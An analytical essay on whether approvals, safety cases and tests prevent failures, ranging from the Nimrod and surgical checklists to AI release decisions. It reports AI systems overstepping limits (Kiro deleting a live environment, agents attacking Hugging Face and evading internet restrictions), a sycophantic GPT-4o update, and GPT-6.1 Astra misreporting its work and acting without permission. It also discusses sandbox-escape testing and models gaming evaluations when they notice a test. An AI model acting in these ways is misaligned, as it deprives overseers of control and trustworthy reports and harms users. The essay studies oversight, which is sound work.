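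### A bug that several reviewers missed

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, attributes weeks of complaints about its coding agent to three changes, one of which contained a bug. The company later tested whether a different reviewer could find the bug.

That change, released on March 26, was meant to reduce the cost of resuming a session after a break of more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the agent's older reasoning once, but it did so again at every later turn, so the agent lost track of why it was doing things and began to repeat itself. The change had passed multiple human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic's staff had used the product without noticing the bug.

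The bug was hard to notice because it appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. It also arose from how three parts of the product worked together, so someone who read the code for only one part could easily miss it.

Anthropic later had two of its AI models review the change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the code repositories needed for context, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that another reviewer with the same limited view of the code would probably have missed it. But the test covered only one bug, and Anthropic does not report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raised or whether it would have found the bug without the extra code. Opus 4.7 also came out three weeks after the faulty change, so most companies could not have used it at the time. Anthropic is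 now giving its AI reviewer access to more repositories.

The other two changes contained no coding error. On March 4, Anthropic reduced the agent's default reasoning effort because some users were waiting too long for answers. In its tests, the lower setting had slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter. Users preferred higher intelligence, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. An approver might have judged the trade-off differently, but a trial with a small share of users would have been a better way to find out what users wanted.

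On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that told the agent to keep its answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop in performance on one of them. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it. An approver could have helped by requiring the broader evaluations before release, but only if those evaluations had then revealed the problem. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every such change, and plans gradual rollouts for changes that might make the agent less capable.

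Users noticed the decline before Anthropic could explain it. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The explanation comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't easily check whether these three changes account for all the complaints.

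### The dispute over Amazon's outages

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about whether AI caused several outages and about what the company did next. The dispute began with a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to Reuters' summary of the newspaper's report, engineers let an AI coding agent called Kiro make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

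Amazon blamed user error, specifically a role with the wrong access permissions, in a rebuttal that GeekWire called unusually pointed. It said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The event affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

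The two explanations of the December event are compatible. An agent could have deleted the system because a person had given it too much access. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a summary of the coverage, reports that Kiro normally needs approval from two people but had its operator's permissions. According to a similar summary by Particle News, employees said the changes went through without a second person's approval.

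If those second-hand details are right, another approver would have had a good chance of preventing this failure. A request to delete a live system is short and alarming, and an engineer can question it without reading any code. But the agent's permissions apparently let it avoid an existing approval rule, much as Swedbank's staff avoided theirs. Amazon now requires peer review for access to production systems, the ones customers use. If a colleague must now check such permissions before an engineer or agent receives them, the rule addresses the misconfigured role more directly than a sign-off on code would.

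The argument resumed in March 2026, after outages on Amazon's retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents in a week, including one that prevented customers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times saw a briefing note for an internal meeting that described a "trend of incidents" with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors (*After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026, Ars Technica's republication of the newspaper's story). According to the newspaper, someone deleted the reference to these changes before the meeting.

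The newspaper also reported a new approval rule. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), a senior vice president wrote that the meeting would help introduce additional safeguards, including sign-off by more senior engineers on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon told Fortune that it had no such requirement. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

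Later articles do little to settle the question. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents the rule as fact but cites only the Financial Times. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* also treats additional senior reviews as established, without new evidence. Roytburg cites CNBC, which obtained internal documents in which the vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. That suggests Amazon planned some extra control, but not necessarily the senior sign-off. The company may have dropped the proposal or applied something narrower. None of these accounts compares outages before and after, so we can't tell from this case whether a senior sign-off works.

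Even if Amazon's account is correct, the reported rule might not have stopped the wiki incident. A senior engineer who had worked on the system might have known that the page was out of date, but one who looked up the answer in the same wiki would have repeated the mistake. The rule would also have had to cover AI advice, not just AI-written code. Removing outdated pages and having the agent show the source and date of its advice would probably be more reliable, because the engineer could then notice the problem without waiting for anyone else.

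### A random sample of failures

These cases are too few and too unusual to show what most failures have in common. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan and colleagues (2014) studied a random sample of 198 user-reported failures in five systems that spread data or work across many computers: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. For each failure, they worked out the cause and what it would take to reproduce it.

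"Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures" found that a unit test, a short program that tests one piece of code, could reproduce 77% of the failures. Nearly all the failures needed no more than three computers to reproduce, although the systems often ran on large clusters and engineers might expect such failures to appear only at that scale.

Yuan and colleagues classed 48 of the failures as catastrophic because they cut off all or most users. In 92% of these, the software detected an error it could have survived but handled it wrongly. In 58%, simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the fault. Some of the mistakes were very basic, such as catching an error without including any code to handle it.

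These figures are good evidence that simple tests could prevent many serious failures, but they don't mean that an ordinary set of tests would have caught 77%. Yuan and colleagues already knew the cause of each failure, so they knew which events a test had to include. Most of the failures needed at least two events, and a tester working beforehand would have had to think of the right combination. The 58% figure depends less on hindsight, because a team can decide in advance to test all error-handling code without knowing which part is faulty.

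The study doesn't compare tests with an additional reviewer. A careful reviewer might have caught some of these faults, such as an empty error handler, but a tool can look for the same pattern in every file. Yuan and colleagues built a static checker called Aspirator to do this, and estimated that it could have prevented over 30% of the catastrophic failures. They also ran it on nine systems, where it found 143 bugs and bad practices that developers confirmed or fixed. A company with similar software could start with the tool and ask its reviewers to concentrate on what the code should do when an error occurs.

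### What incident reports leave out

Collections of failures omit the faults that approvals stopped. The reviewer at the invented company described earlier catches 30 of 50 faults a year. An investigator who studied only the other 20 would find that the reviewer had approved every one, and might conclude that the reviews were useless. Good tests would look equally useless in such a study, because it would include only faults that the tests had missed.

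Failures without an approval can make approvals look more effective than they are. Swedbank's staff skipped the process and the change failed, but that alone doesn't show how much skipping it raised the risk. To estimate that, the regulator, Finansinspektionen, would have needed to know how often similar changes failed with and without the process. It considered the violation neither prolonged nor systematic, so there may have been few other changes that skipped the process.

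Cases such as CrowdStrike's and Anthropic's may make another approver look less useful than one would be on everyday changes, because a fault that gets past a reviewer, several tests and the company's own staff is probably hard to see. Official investigations can have the opposite bias. The SEC and Finansinspektionen were both deciding whether a firm had broken rules on internal controls, so they paid a lot of attention to missing procedures. CrowdStrike and Anthropic investigated themselves and had customers to win back, which may also have biased their accounts.

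Hindsight affects some of these judgments more than others. A technician at Knight who compared all eight servers would almost certainly have noticed the odd one, even without expecting a disaster. A reviewer at CrowdStrike would have had to suspect one particular value among many, and the missing 21st value seems obvious now only because we know where to look.

A company could reduce this problem by mixing the faulty change with sound ones and giving the set to reviewers who haven't heard of the incident. If two in ten find the fault without rejecting many of the sound changes, one more such reviewer would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of stopping it. Anthropic's test of Opus 4.7 partly took this approach.

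Companies could also record the faults that approvals do stop. When an approver sends a change back, engineers could run the original version in a test environment to see whether it fails. If a board rejected eight of every 100 major changes, like the one imagined earlier, engineers would have only those eight to test. These tests would miss faults that appear only with real customers, as well as mistakes that people avoided because they expected someone to check their work.

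## What do safety cases and other safety paperwork achieve?

Safety paperwork helps when writing or reading it leads somebody to find a danger and deal with it. It can also be complete, signed and badly wrong. Few studies have measured whether safety cases make systems safer, so much of the debate relies on one aircraft accident. Surgical checklists have better data, but a trial led by enthusiasts and a province-wide mandate had very different results.

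### A safety case for a booking fee

A safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two, according to the AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies advanced AI. The theatre would hardly write one for its booking fee, but a case this small shows the parts:

- **Claim:** nobody who orders tickets during the Christmas sale pays the booking fee twice for one order.
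- **Argument:** the page can charge twice in only two ways, when a customer reloads it or when two copies of an order arrive together. The code blocks both.
- **Evidence:** a test that reloads the page, and a run of 10,000 simulated orders in which copies arrive together.

An engineer then points out that the simulated orders all went to one server, while the live site uses two. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe the claim is false, from an undercutting one, which is only a reason to doubt it. A bank statement showing two fees would rebut the claim. The engineer's point undercuts it, because the page may work on two servers but nobody has tested that. The theatre can answer him by repeating the run on both. A colleague might also attack the argument by finding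 a third way to charge twice, such as through a gift voucher.

The claim covers only the Christmas sale because a safety case applies "in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). If a touring company starts selling the theatre's tickets through its own website in January, the theatre needs a new argument.

It is hard to quantify how convincing a safety case is, so someone still has to read the argument. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one method that counts doubts: a score of 4|5 means the team has resolved four of the five doubts it listed. The method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved doubt should add. If the theatre listed five more trivial doubts and resolved them all, its score would rise to 9|10 with the second server still untested. Other methods calculate a probability that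 the claim is true. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of them would give practitioners trustworthy results, since their inventors usually offer a plausible-looking example and no experiment.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the accident for the government. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, he concluded that fuel had probably overflowed from a tank during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. Design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 had made this possible.

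The aircraft already had a safety case, which was meant to find dangers of this kind. According to passages in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

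*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire risk from the hot duct was among them. At handover meetings, the company still gave the impression that it had finished the work. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read the company's reports, and the ministry team accepted the work. The team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed the fire risk as tolerable. Three organisations had a chance to stop the process. A fourth signature would have made no difference if the signer had read as little, but a reader who counted the open hazards could have objected.

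Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, since all three design flaws were present only after 1989. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the resulting safety case as a documentary exercise rather than an analytical one. It also quotes Lord Cullen, who led an inquiry into a rail disaster, as saying that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

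Critics and defenders of safety cases both cite the loss of the RAF Nimrod. According to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the Haddon-Cave review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. But Haddon-Cave's complaint was about the Nimrod's own safety case. He wrote, in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, that a case drawn up with proper skill would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. He recommended a new approach to safety cases rather than abolishing them, and the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, as he noted in a statement that December. His judgment about what a better case would have achieved is plausible, but it relies on hindsight, as the other incident reports do.

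### Do safety cases encourage people to see what they want to see?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to the method itself. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) and her other papers argue that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, because of confirmation bias, the habit of favouring whatever supports a conclusion already reached. An engineer who has to argue that the booking fee is correct will think of the two routes to a double charge that he has already blocked. If the theatre offered him £100 for every way to make the page charge twice, he would probably also think of the route that uses the voucher.

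Confirmation bias could also spread to whoever approves the safety case. On a safety engineers' mailing list, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's concern that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when they ought to be adversaries (Rae and Ladkin, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, 2014). Hobbs (2015) says in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of this bias.

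Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have developed methods for writing these cases, largely accept the diagnosis. Their *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls confirmation bias a natural concern, because the team is building a case to support its own system. Good outside reviewers help, but they tend to arrive only periodically and near the end. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore have the team search for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) from the beginning and document the search. The team could also write a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe. The case has to state any doubts that remain at the end, and someone has to accept them.

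A countercase helps if its author tries hard to make it strong, but an author who wants the system approved can easily write a feeble one, answer it and appear thorough. Auditors in Gujarat reported pollution more truthfully once the plants no longer chose and paid them, which suggests that someone who gains nothing from approval should write the countercase.

Others doubt that safety cases are especially prone to confirmation bias. Peter Ladkin replied to Rae by asking why the engineers who approve aircraft designs for the US aviation authority don't suffer from it "in spades". Another post on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that companies present the same cases for the same equipment under both systems, and that assessors approach them the same way. This is one expert's experience, not a measurement, but the challenge is fair. Any approval that rests on the applicant's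 evidence may invite the bias, including approval of a pull request with a confident description.

Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) looked for examples of assurance cases and described twelve uses from a range of fields. The term is broader than "safety case" and includes arguments about security and reliability. For a second NASA report, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), they reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits, such as more complete coverage of a system's risks, and set out the evidence for and against each. The report helps explain how the method might help, but testimony from its users can't establish that it prevents accidents.

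Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, acknowledge that many people question whether the benefits justify the substantial cost. They reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that companies only write the case at the end, but they consider the criticism about confirmation bias credible. Researchers could test the benefits directly by giving several teams the same design with planted hazards. Half the teams would write a safety case, half would spend the same hours trying to break the system, and the researchers would count the hazards each group found.

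### When a second line of evidence lowers confidence

Engineers often support an important claim with two separate lines of evidence, so that a mistake in one doesn't invalidate the whole case. For the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, one might be a long series of tests without a failure and the other a formal proof. The benefit depends partly on whether the two lines share weaknesses, as with the pairs of checks in the earlier formula.

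In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) calculated the probabilities for an idealised argument that combined testing with verification. In one reasonably plausible version, adding the second line of evidence reduced the remaining doubt to a third. In other versions, adding a second line that entirely supported the claim lowered their confidence.

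An invented example, simpler than theirs, shows how good news can do this. Suppose half of all new payment pages are sound. The theatre runs an automated security scan and an automated load test on its page. Both tools raise many false alarms, so each gives a clean report to only 30% of sound pages, and to 3% of faulty ones. There is also a 10% chance that someone has connected both tools to an empty copy of the page, in which case both reports are clean regardless of the real page's condition. The table shows the expected results for 2,000 such pages, if the tools' results are otherwise unrelated.

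| Result | Sound pages | Faulty pages | Chance that a page with this result is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| First report clean | 370 | 127 | 74% |
| Both reports clean | 181 | about 101 | 64% |

Either clean report alone would be reassuring, but the two together suggest that the tools have the wrong connection, because a sound page rarely gets two clean reports and an empty copy always does. If each tool had its own connection, with a separate one-in-ten chance of error, two clean reports would raise the chance that the page is sound to 89%. The theatre could also plant a fault in the page and check that the tools report it. Once the theatre had confirmed the connection this way and removed the fault, two clean reports would make the page about 99% likely to be sound.

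Littlewood and Wright took no position on how often this happens with real systems and real experts. The example depends on tools that rarely give clean reports and a flaw that would affect both. Approvals can meet those conditions. If careful reviewers nearly always have a question about a large change, three approvals without any questions may mean nobody opened it.

### Why safety duties accumulate

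In *Safety clutter*, Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker (2018) define the term as procedures, documents and activities undertaken in the name of safety that do not make the work itself safer. They say clutter can build up when two duties overlap, when a rule that makes sense for one dangerous job spreads to all jobs, or when a procedure grows more detailed than the task requires.

All three could happen at the theatre. After the double charge, a manager adds a form where engineers confirm they have tested the booking fee. A year later, an automated test checks the fee on every change, so the form duplicates the test. By then the form also covers changes to the seating map and the opening hours, and has grown from one question to twelve.

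Adding a duty is easier than removing one. A manager who adds a form after an incident can show that she has acted, while the engineers who fill it in do most of the extra work. Removing the form would save everyone a few minutes, but people may blame her if another customer pays twice, even if the form would have made no difference. Incidents also regularly prompt managers to add duties, while few events prompt anyone to review the old ones. At the invented company with 1,000 changes a year, a ten-minute form takes 167 hours a year, but each engineer loses so little time that nobody may think it worth objecting.

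Rae and colleagues draw on existing theory and research to explain how clutter could arise, but they don't measure how much of a typical organisation's safety work is clutter. They suggest asking whether an activity contributes to safety, how confident people are in the answer, and whether they agree. If people disagree about a form, it is worth finding out why before deleting it, because the person who defends it may know of a use that others have forgotten. A record of who accepted a risk may matter to a court or auditor even if it prevents no accidents. The FCA found that firms with longer-standing governance had fewer incidents, which is another reason to remove duties one at a time and watch what happens. An organisation could also give new duties an end date, so that they lapse unless someone argues for keeping them.

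### One checklist, two results

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The operating team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, and someone reads the items aloud. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and counts the instruments and sponges.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. Many health systems then made it compulsory. Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of a checklist from July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used the resulting data to compare the three months before hospitals adopted a checklist with the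 three months after.

| | Eight hospitals, 2009 study | Ontario, 2014 study |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

The Ontario figures are adjusted for differences between patients, and both changes could be due to chance. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death to a very slight rise. The mandate may have saved some lives, but it did not produce the halving of deaths that the first study seemed to find.

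One explanation is that Ontario's teams ticked the boxes without doing what the items required. The evidence of nearly complete use came from the hospitals' own reports. In the 2009 study, researchers measured six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. What people did in the operating room had changed, though the checklist itself may not have been the cause. Those hospitals had also volunteered, and local teams introduced the checklist with training and feedback.

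Another possibility is that the first study overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway, and staff who knew researchers were watching may have taken more care.

Ontario's hospitals may also have had less room for improvement, because their death rate before the checklist was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate after it. The first study partly supports this. At its four hospitals in richer countries, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. But complications at those hospitals still fell by almost a third, and there was no similar drop in Ontario. The Ontario study relied on administrative records, which can miss complications a trained observer would notice, though they are unlikely to miss many deaths.

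These explanations could all be partly right. A company that adds a "tested on a phone" box to its approval form can examine the first most easily, by counting how many changes people actually test on a phone before and after the box appears. If the number doesn't change, the box has only added work.

### Safety cases for training AI models

An early kind of AI safety case rests on inability, the claim that a model can't cause some severe harm because it lacks the skill. The evidence is tests in which the model tries and fails. The AI Security Institute wrote *Safety cases at AISI* before taking its current name in February 2025. At the time, it thought models lacked the capabilities needed for dangers such as an irreversible loss of human control. It expected stronger models to require different evidence and planned to sketch safety cases for them in advance. An inability argument has to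 be made again for each new model, and it fails as soon as a model passes the tests.

OpenAI turned to safety cases after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In this training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

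The proposal requires evidence in three areas. For alignment, or whether the model acts as its developers intend, people and AI agents review the training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating. For containment, models from the training runs try to break out of the sandbox, the closed environment in which they work. For monitoring, a system must reliably catch known kinds of misbehaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block progress. This addresses a serious undercutting defeater, because good test results would be nearly worthless if the model behaved well only when it noticed a test.

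According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team first writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the safety case's argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond before the case goes to the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the case's claims. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and OpenAI would have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new security flaw invalidated the case.

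The dissent report is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's countercase, and giving it to another team is better than having the authors criticise their own work. It may add more than the third veto does. All three leaders would read the same documents and work for a company that wants the model, so they could easily miss the same problem. Their vetoes would be more useful if each leader had to examine a different part of the evidence, or if the dissenter's career didn't depend on any of the three. The proposal does make the leader of a run answerable for its safety case in performance reviews, which could discourage the kind of handover that happened with the Nimrod.

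The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but doubts that the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power isn't held at just one level of management. His worry about "the enumeration pattern" resembles the problem with the theatre's argument. A list of safeguards covers the dangers its writers thought of, but a safety case also needs a reason to believe there are no others.

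The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, under the oversight of a board committee, so it is unclear how many of them anyone outside the management chain will examine.

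Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors whose work would complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of the four, Apollo Research, will examine claims that could appear in a safety case, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions and that any reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. Apollo can see training data and unreleased models, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessors but says their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

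Publication will let outsiders judge these assessors' work, which gives the assessors a reason to read the evidence. QinetiQ seems to have lacked that reason. But the September proposal gives the vetoes to OpenAI's own leaders, and the AI Security Institute has no legal power to stop a training run. If the institute or Apollo found a flaw in a safety case, it would have to persuade the company to act.

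## What evidence do approvals of AI releases rest on?

AI developers base their release decisions mainly on tests that they design, run and interpret themselves. Such a test can stop a release only if it measures the behaviour that turns out to matter and the company treats a bad result as a reason to wait. When OpenAI released a harmful update in April 2025, it had neither a test for the relevant behaviour nor a rule that a bad result should delay the release. It apparently had both in September 2026, when it shelved a new model. Under new rules, outside auditors mostly check a developer's procedures and have no power to stop a release.

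### From capability tests to a system card

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Nobody writes its behaviour line by line, so an approver can't read it as a reviewer reads code and has to rely on tests. OpenAI's policy on severe risks is its Preparedness Framework. Under the version of April 2025, a release goes roughly like this:

1. Staff test whether the model could contribute to severe harm through biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to such harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones.
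2. At High, the company needs adequate safeguards before release. At Critical, it needs them during development too.
3. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.
4. For big launches, OpenAI publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's safety tests.

The safety cases and internal-use reviews described in the previous section came later.

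Anthropic rewrote its counterpart, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. The policy now relies on Risk Reports, in which the company explains what its models can do, what could go wrong and how its safeguards reduce the danger. Anthropic also dropped an earlier promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, so an unfavourable report no longer automatically leads to a pause.

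These thresholds cover only catastrophic dangers. A model can stay below all of them and still lie about its work or encourage someone who is making a terrible decision. Developers test for such behaviour separately, but in early 2025 OpenAI gave those tests much less power to block a release.

### An update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28.

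OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update. The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions about subjects such as maths and coding, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

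No evaluation in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the process. OpenAI had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's impressions, and it relied on the numbers.

Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, called this the biggest miss. OpenAI also concluded it had made the wrong call. But letting any uneasy tester block a release would also block some good updates. To judge whether such a veto would be worthwhile, OpenAI would need to know how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well, which its post-mortem doesn't report.

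The A/B test was also not fully independent of the training. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests use the same kind of ratings to judge the result. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, the training produces more flattery, and that flattery scores as an improvement in the test. A larger test would have made the result more precise but would not have revealed this problem.

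A different measurement might have revealed it. For example, a tester could show the model the same bad business plan many times, presenting it as her own idea half the time and as a stranger's the other half, and measure how much more favorable the feedback is when the plan is presented as hers.

Combining several changes in one update may also have contributed. These included the new use of ratings, better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI evaluated the combined model, but none of those evaluations tested for sycophancy.

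Another approver would have seen the same good results and vague doubts, and might well have approved the update too. Monitoring after release worked better. By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. These steps limited the number of people affected, but they couldn't undo any decisions people had already made because the chatbot encouraged them to.

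### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October 2026, but said on September 28 that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do, without checking back.

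According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done.

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
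|---|---|---|
| Favourable evidence | Offline evaluations and users' ratings | Less giving up on hard tasks |
| Warning before release | Some testers felt the behaviour was off | Tests found more deception than in the previous model, and unauthorised actions |
| Did a test measure the fault? | No | Yes |
| Did the company treat the fault as a reason to block? | No | Yes |
| Decision | Released, then withdrawn | Shelved |

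The clearest difference is that OpenAI had measured the faults that worried it. A tester can compare a model's account of its work with a log of what it did, and a mismatch is harder to dismiss than a feeling that something is wrong. OpenAI could also compare the new model with the old one, so it could see that the new model was worse without deciding how much deception is acceptable in general.

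OpenAI's rules had also changed. In early 2025, the company used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. After the GPT-4o episode, it promised to treat deception, unreliability and similar problems as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B tests looked good. The Astra decision fits that promise, but the news reports don't establish that the promise caused it, and they don't mention an additional approver.

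Outside pressure may have mattered as much. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* lists the company's troubles that summer. After the attack on Hugging Face, another agent had got round its internet restrictions, and OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety verification. OpenAI would have struggled to defend releasing a model that acted without permission, because the same fault had just embarrassed the company.

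Refusing the release still had a commercial cost, because Anthropic launched a new model the same day and OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin. But OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further, so it lost a launch and not the whole investment. A company might find it harder to refuse a release if a bad result meant starting again.

A single refusal doesn't show how well the process works. The reports give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI set the standard before seeing the results. Jain described safety and alignment decisions as involving "a trade-off", which suggests the standard could change. As with the approval boards at British financial firms, we would also need to know what happened in the cases decided the other way, which here are the models OpenAI approved. Some of those may have had faults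 that its tests didn't measure.

### Outside auditors and what they may examine

In both cases, OpenAI judged its own model using its own evidence. Several new arrangements would bring in outsiders, with different amounts of access and power.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsider? | What can the outsider see? | Must the outsider test the model? | Can the outsider stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
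| OpenAI's outside assessors, November 2026 | OpenAI | For one of them, training data and unreleased models | Depends on the agreement | No, but one will publish reports |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The company | Whatever the company agrees to | No | No |
| California's registered auditors | The company | Whatever the company agrees to, but the audit report must state the gaps | No | No |
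| California's recommendations, November 2026 | The state would set the standards for testing | Every stage of training, development and deployment | Yes | The state could order a shutdown in an emergency |

The OpenAI assessors whose agreements the previous section described are the closest of these to embedded evaluators, who work inside a company over time. But they still depend on OpenAI. The AI Security Institute doesn't need OpenAI's money, but it needs OpenAI's permission to examine an unreleased model. An assessor that expects to lose access after a harsh report may write a milder one.

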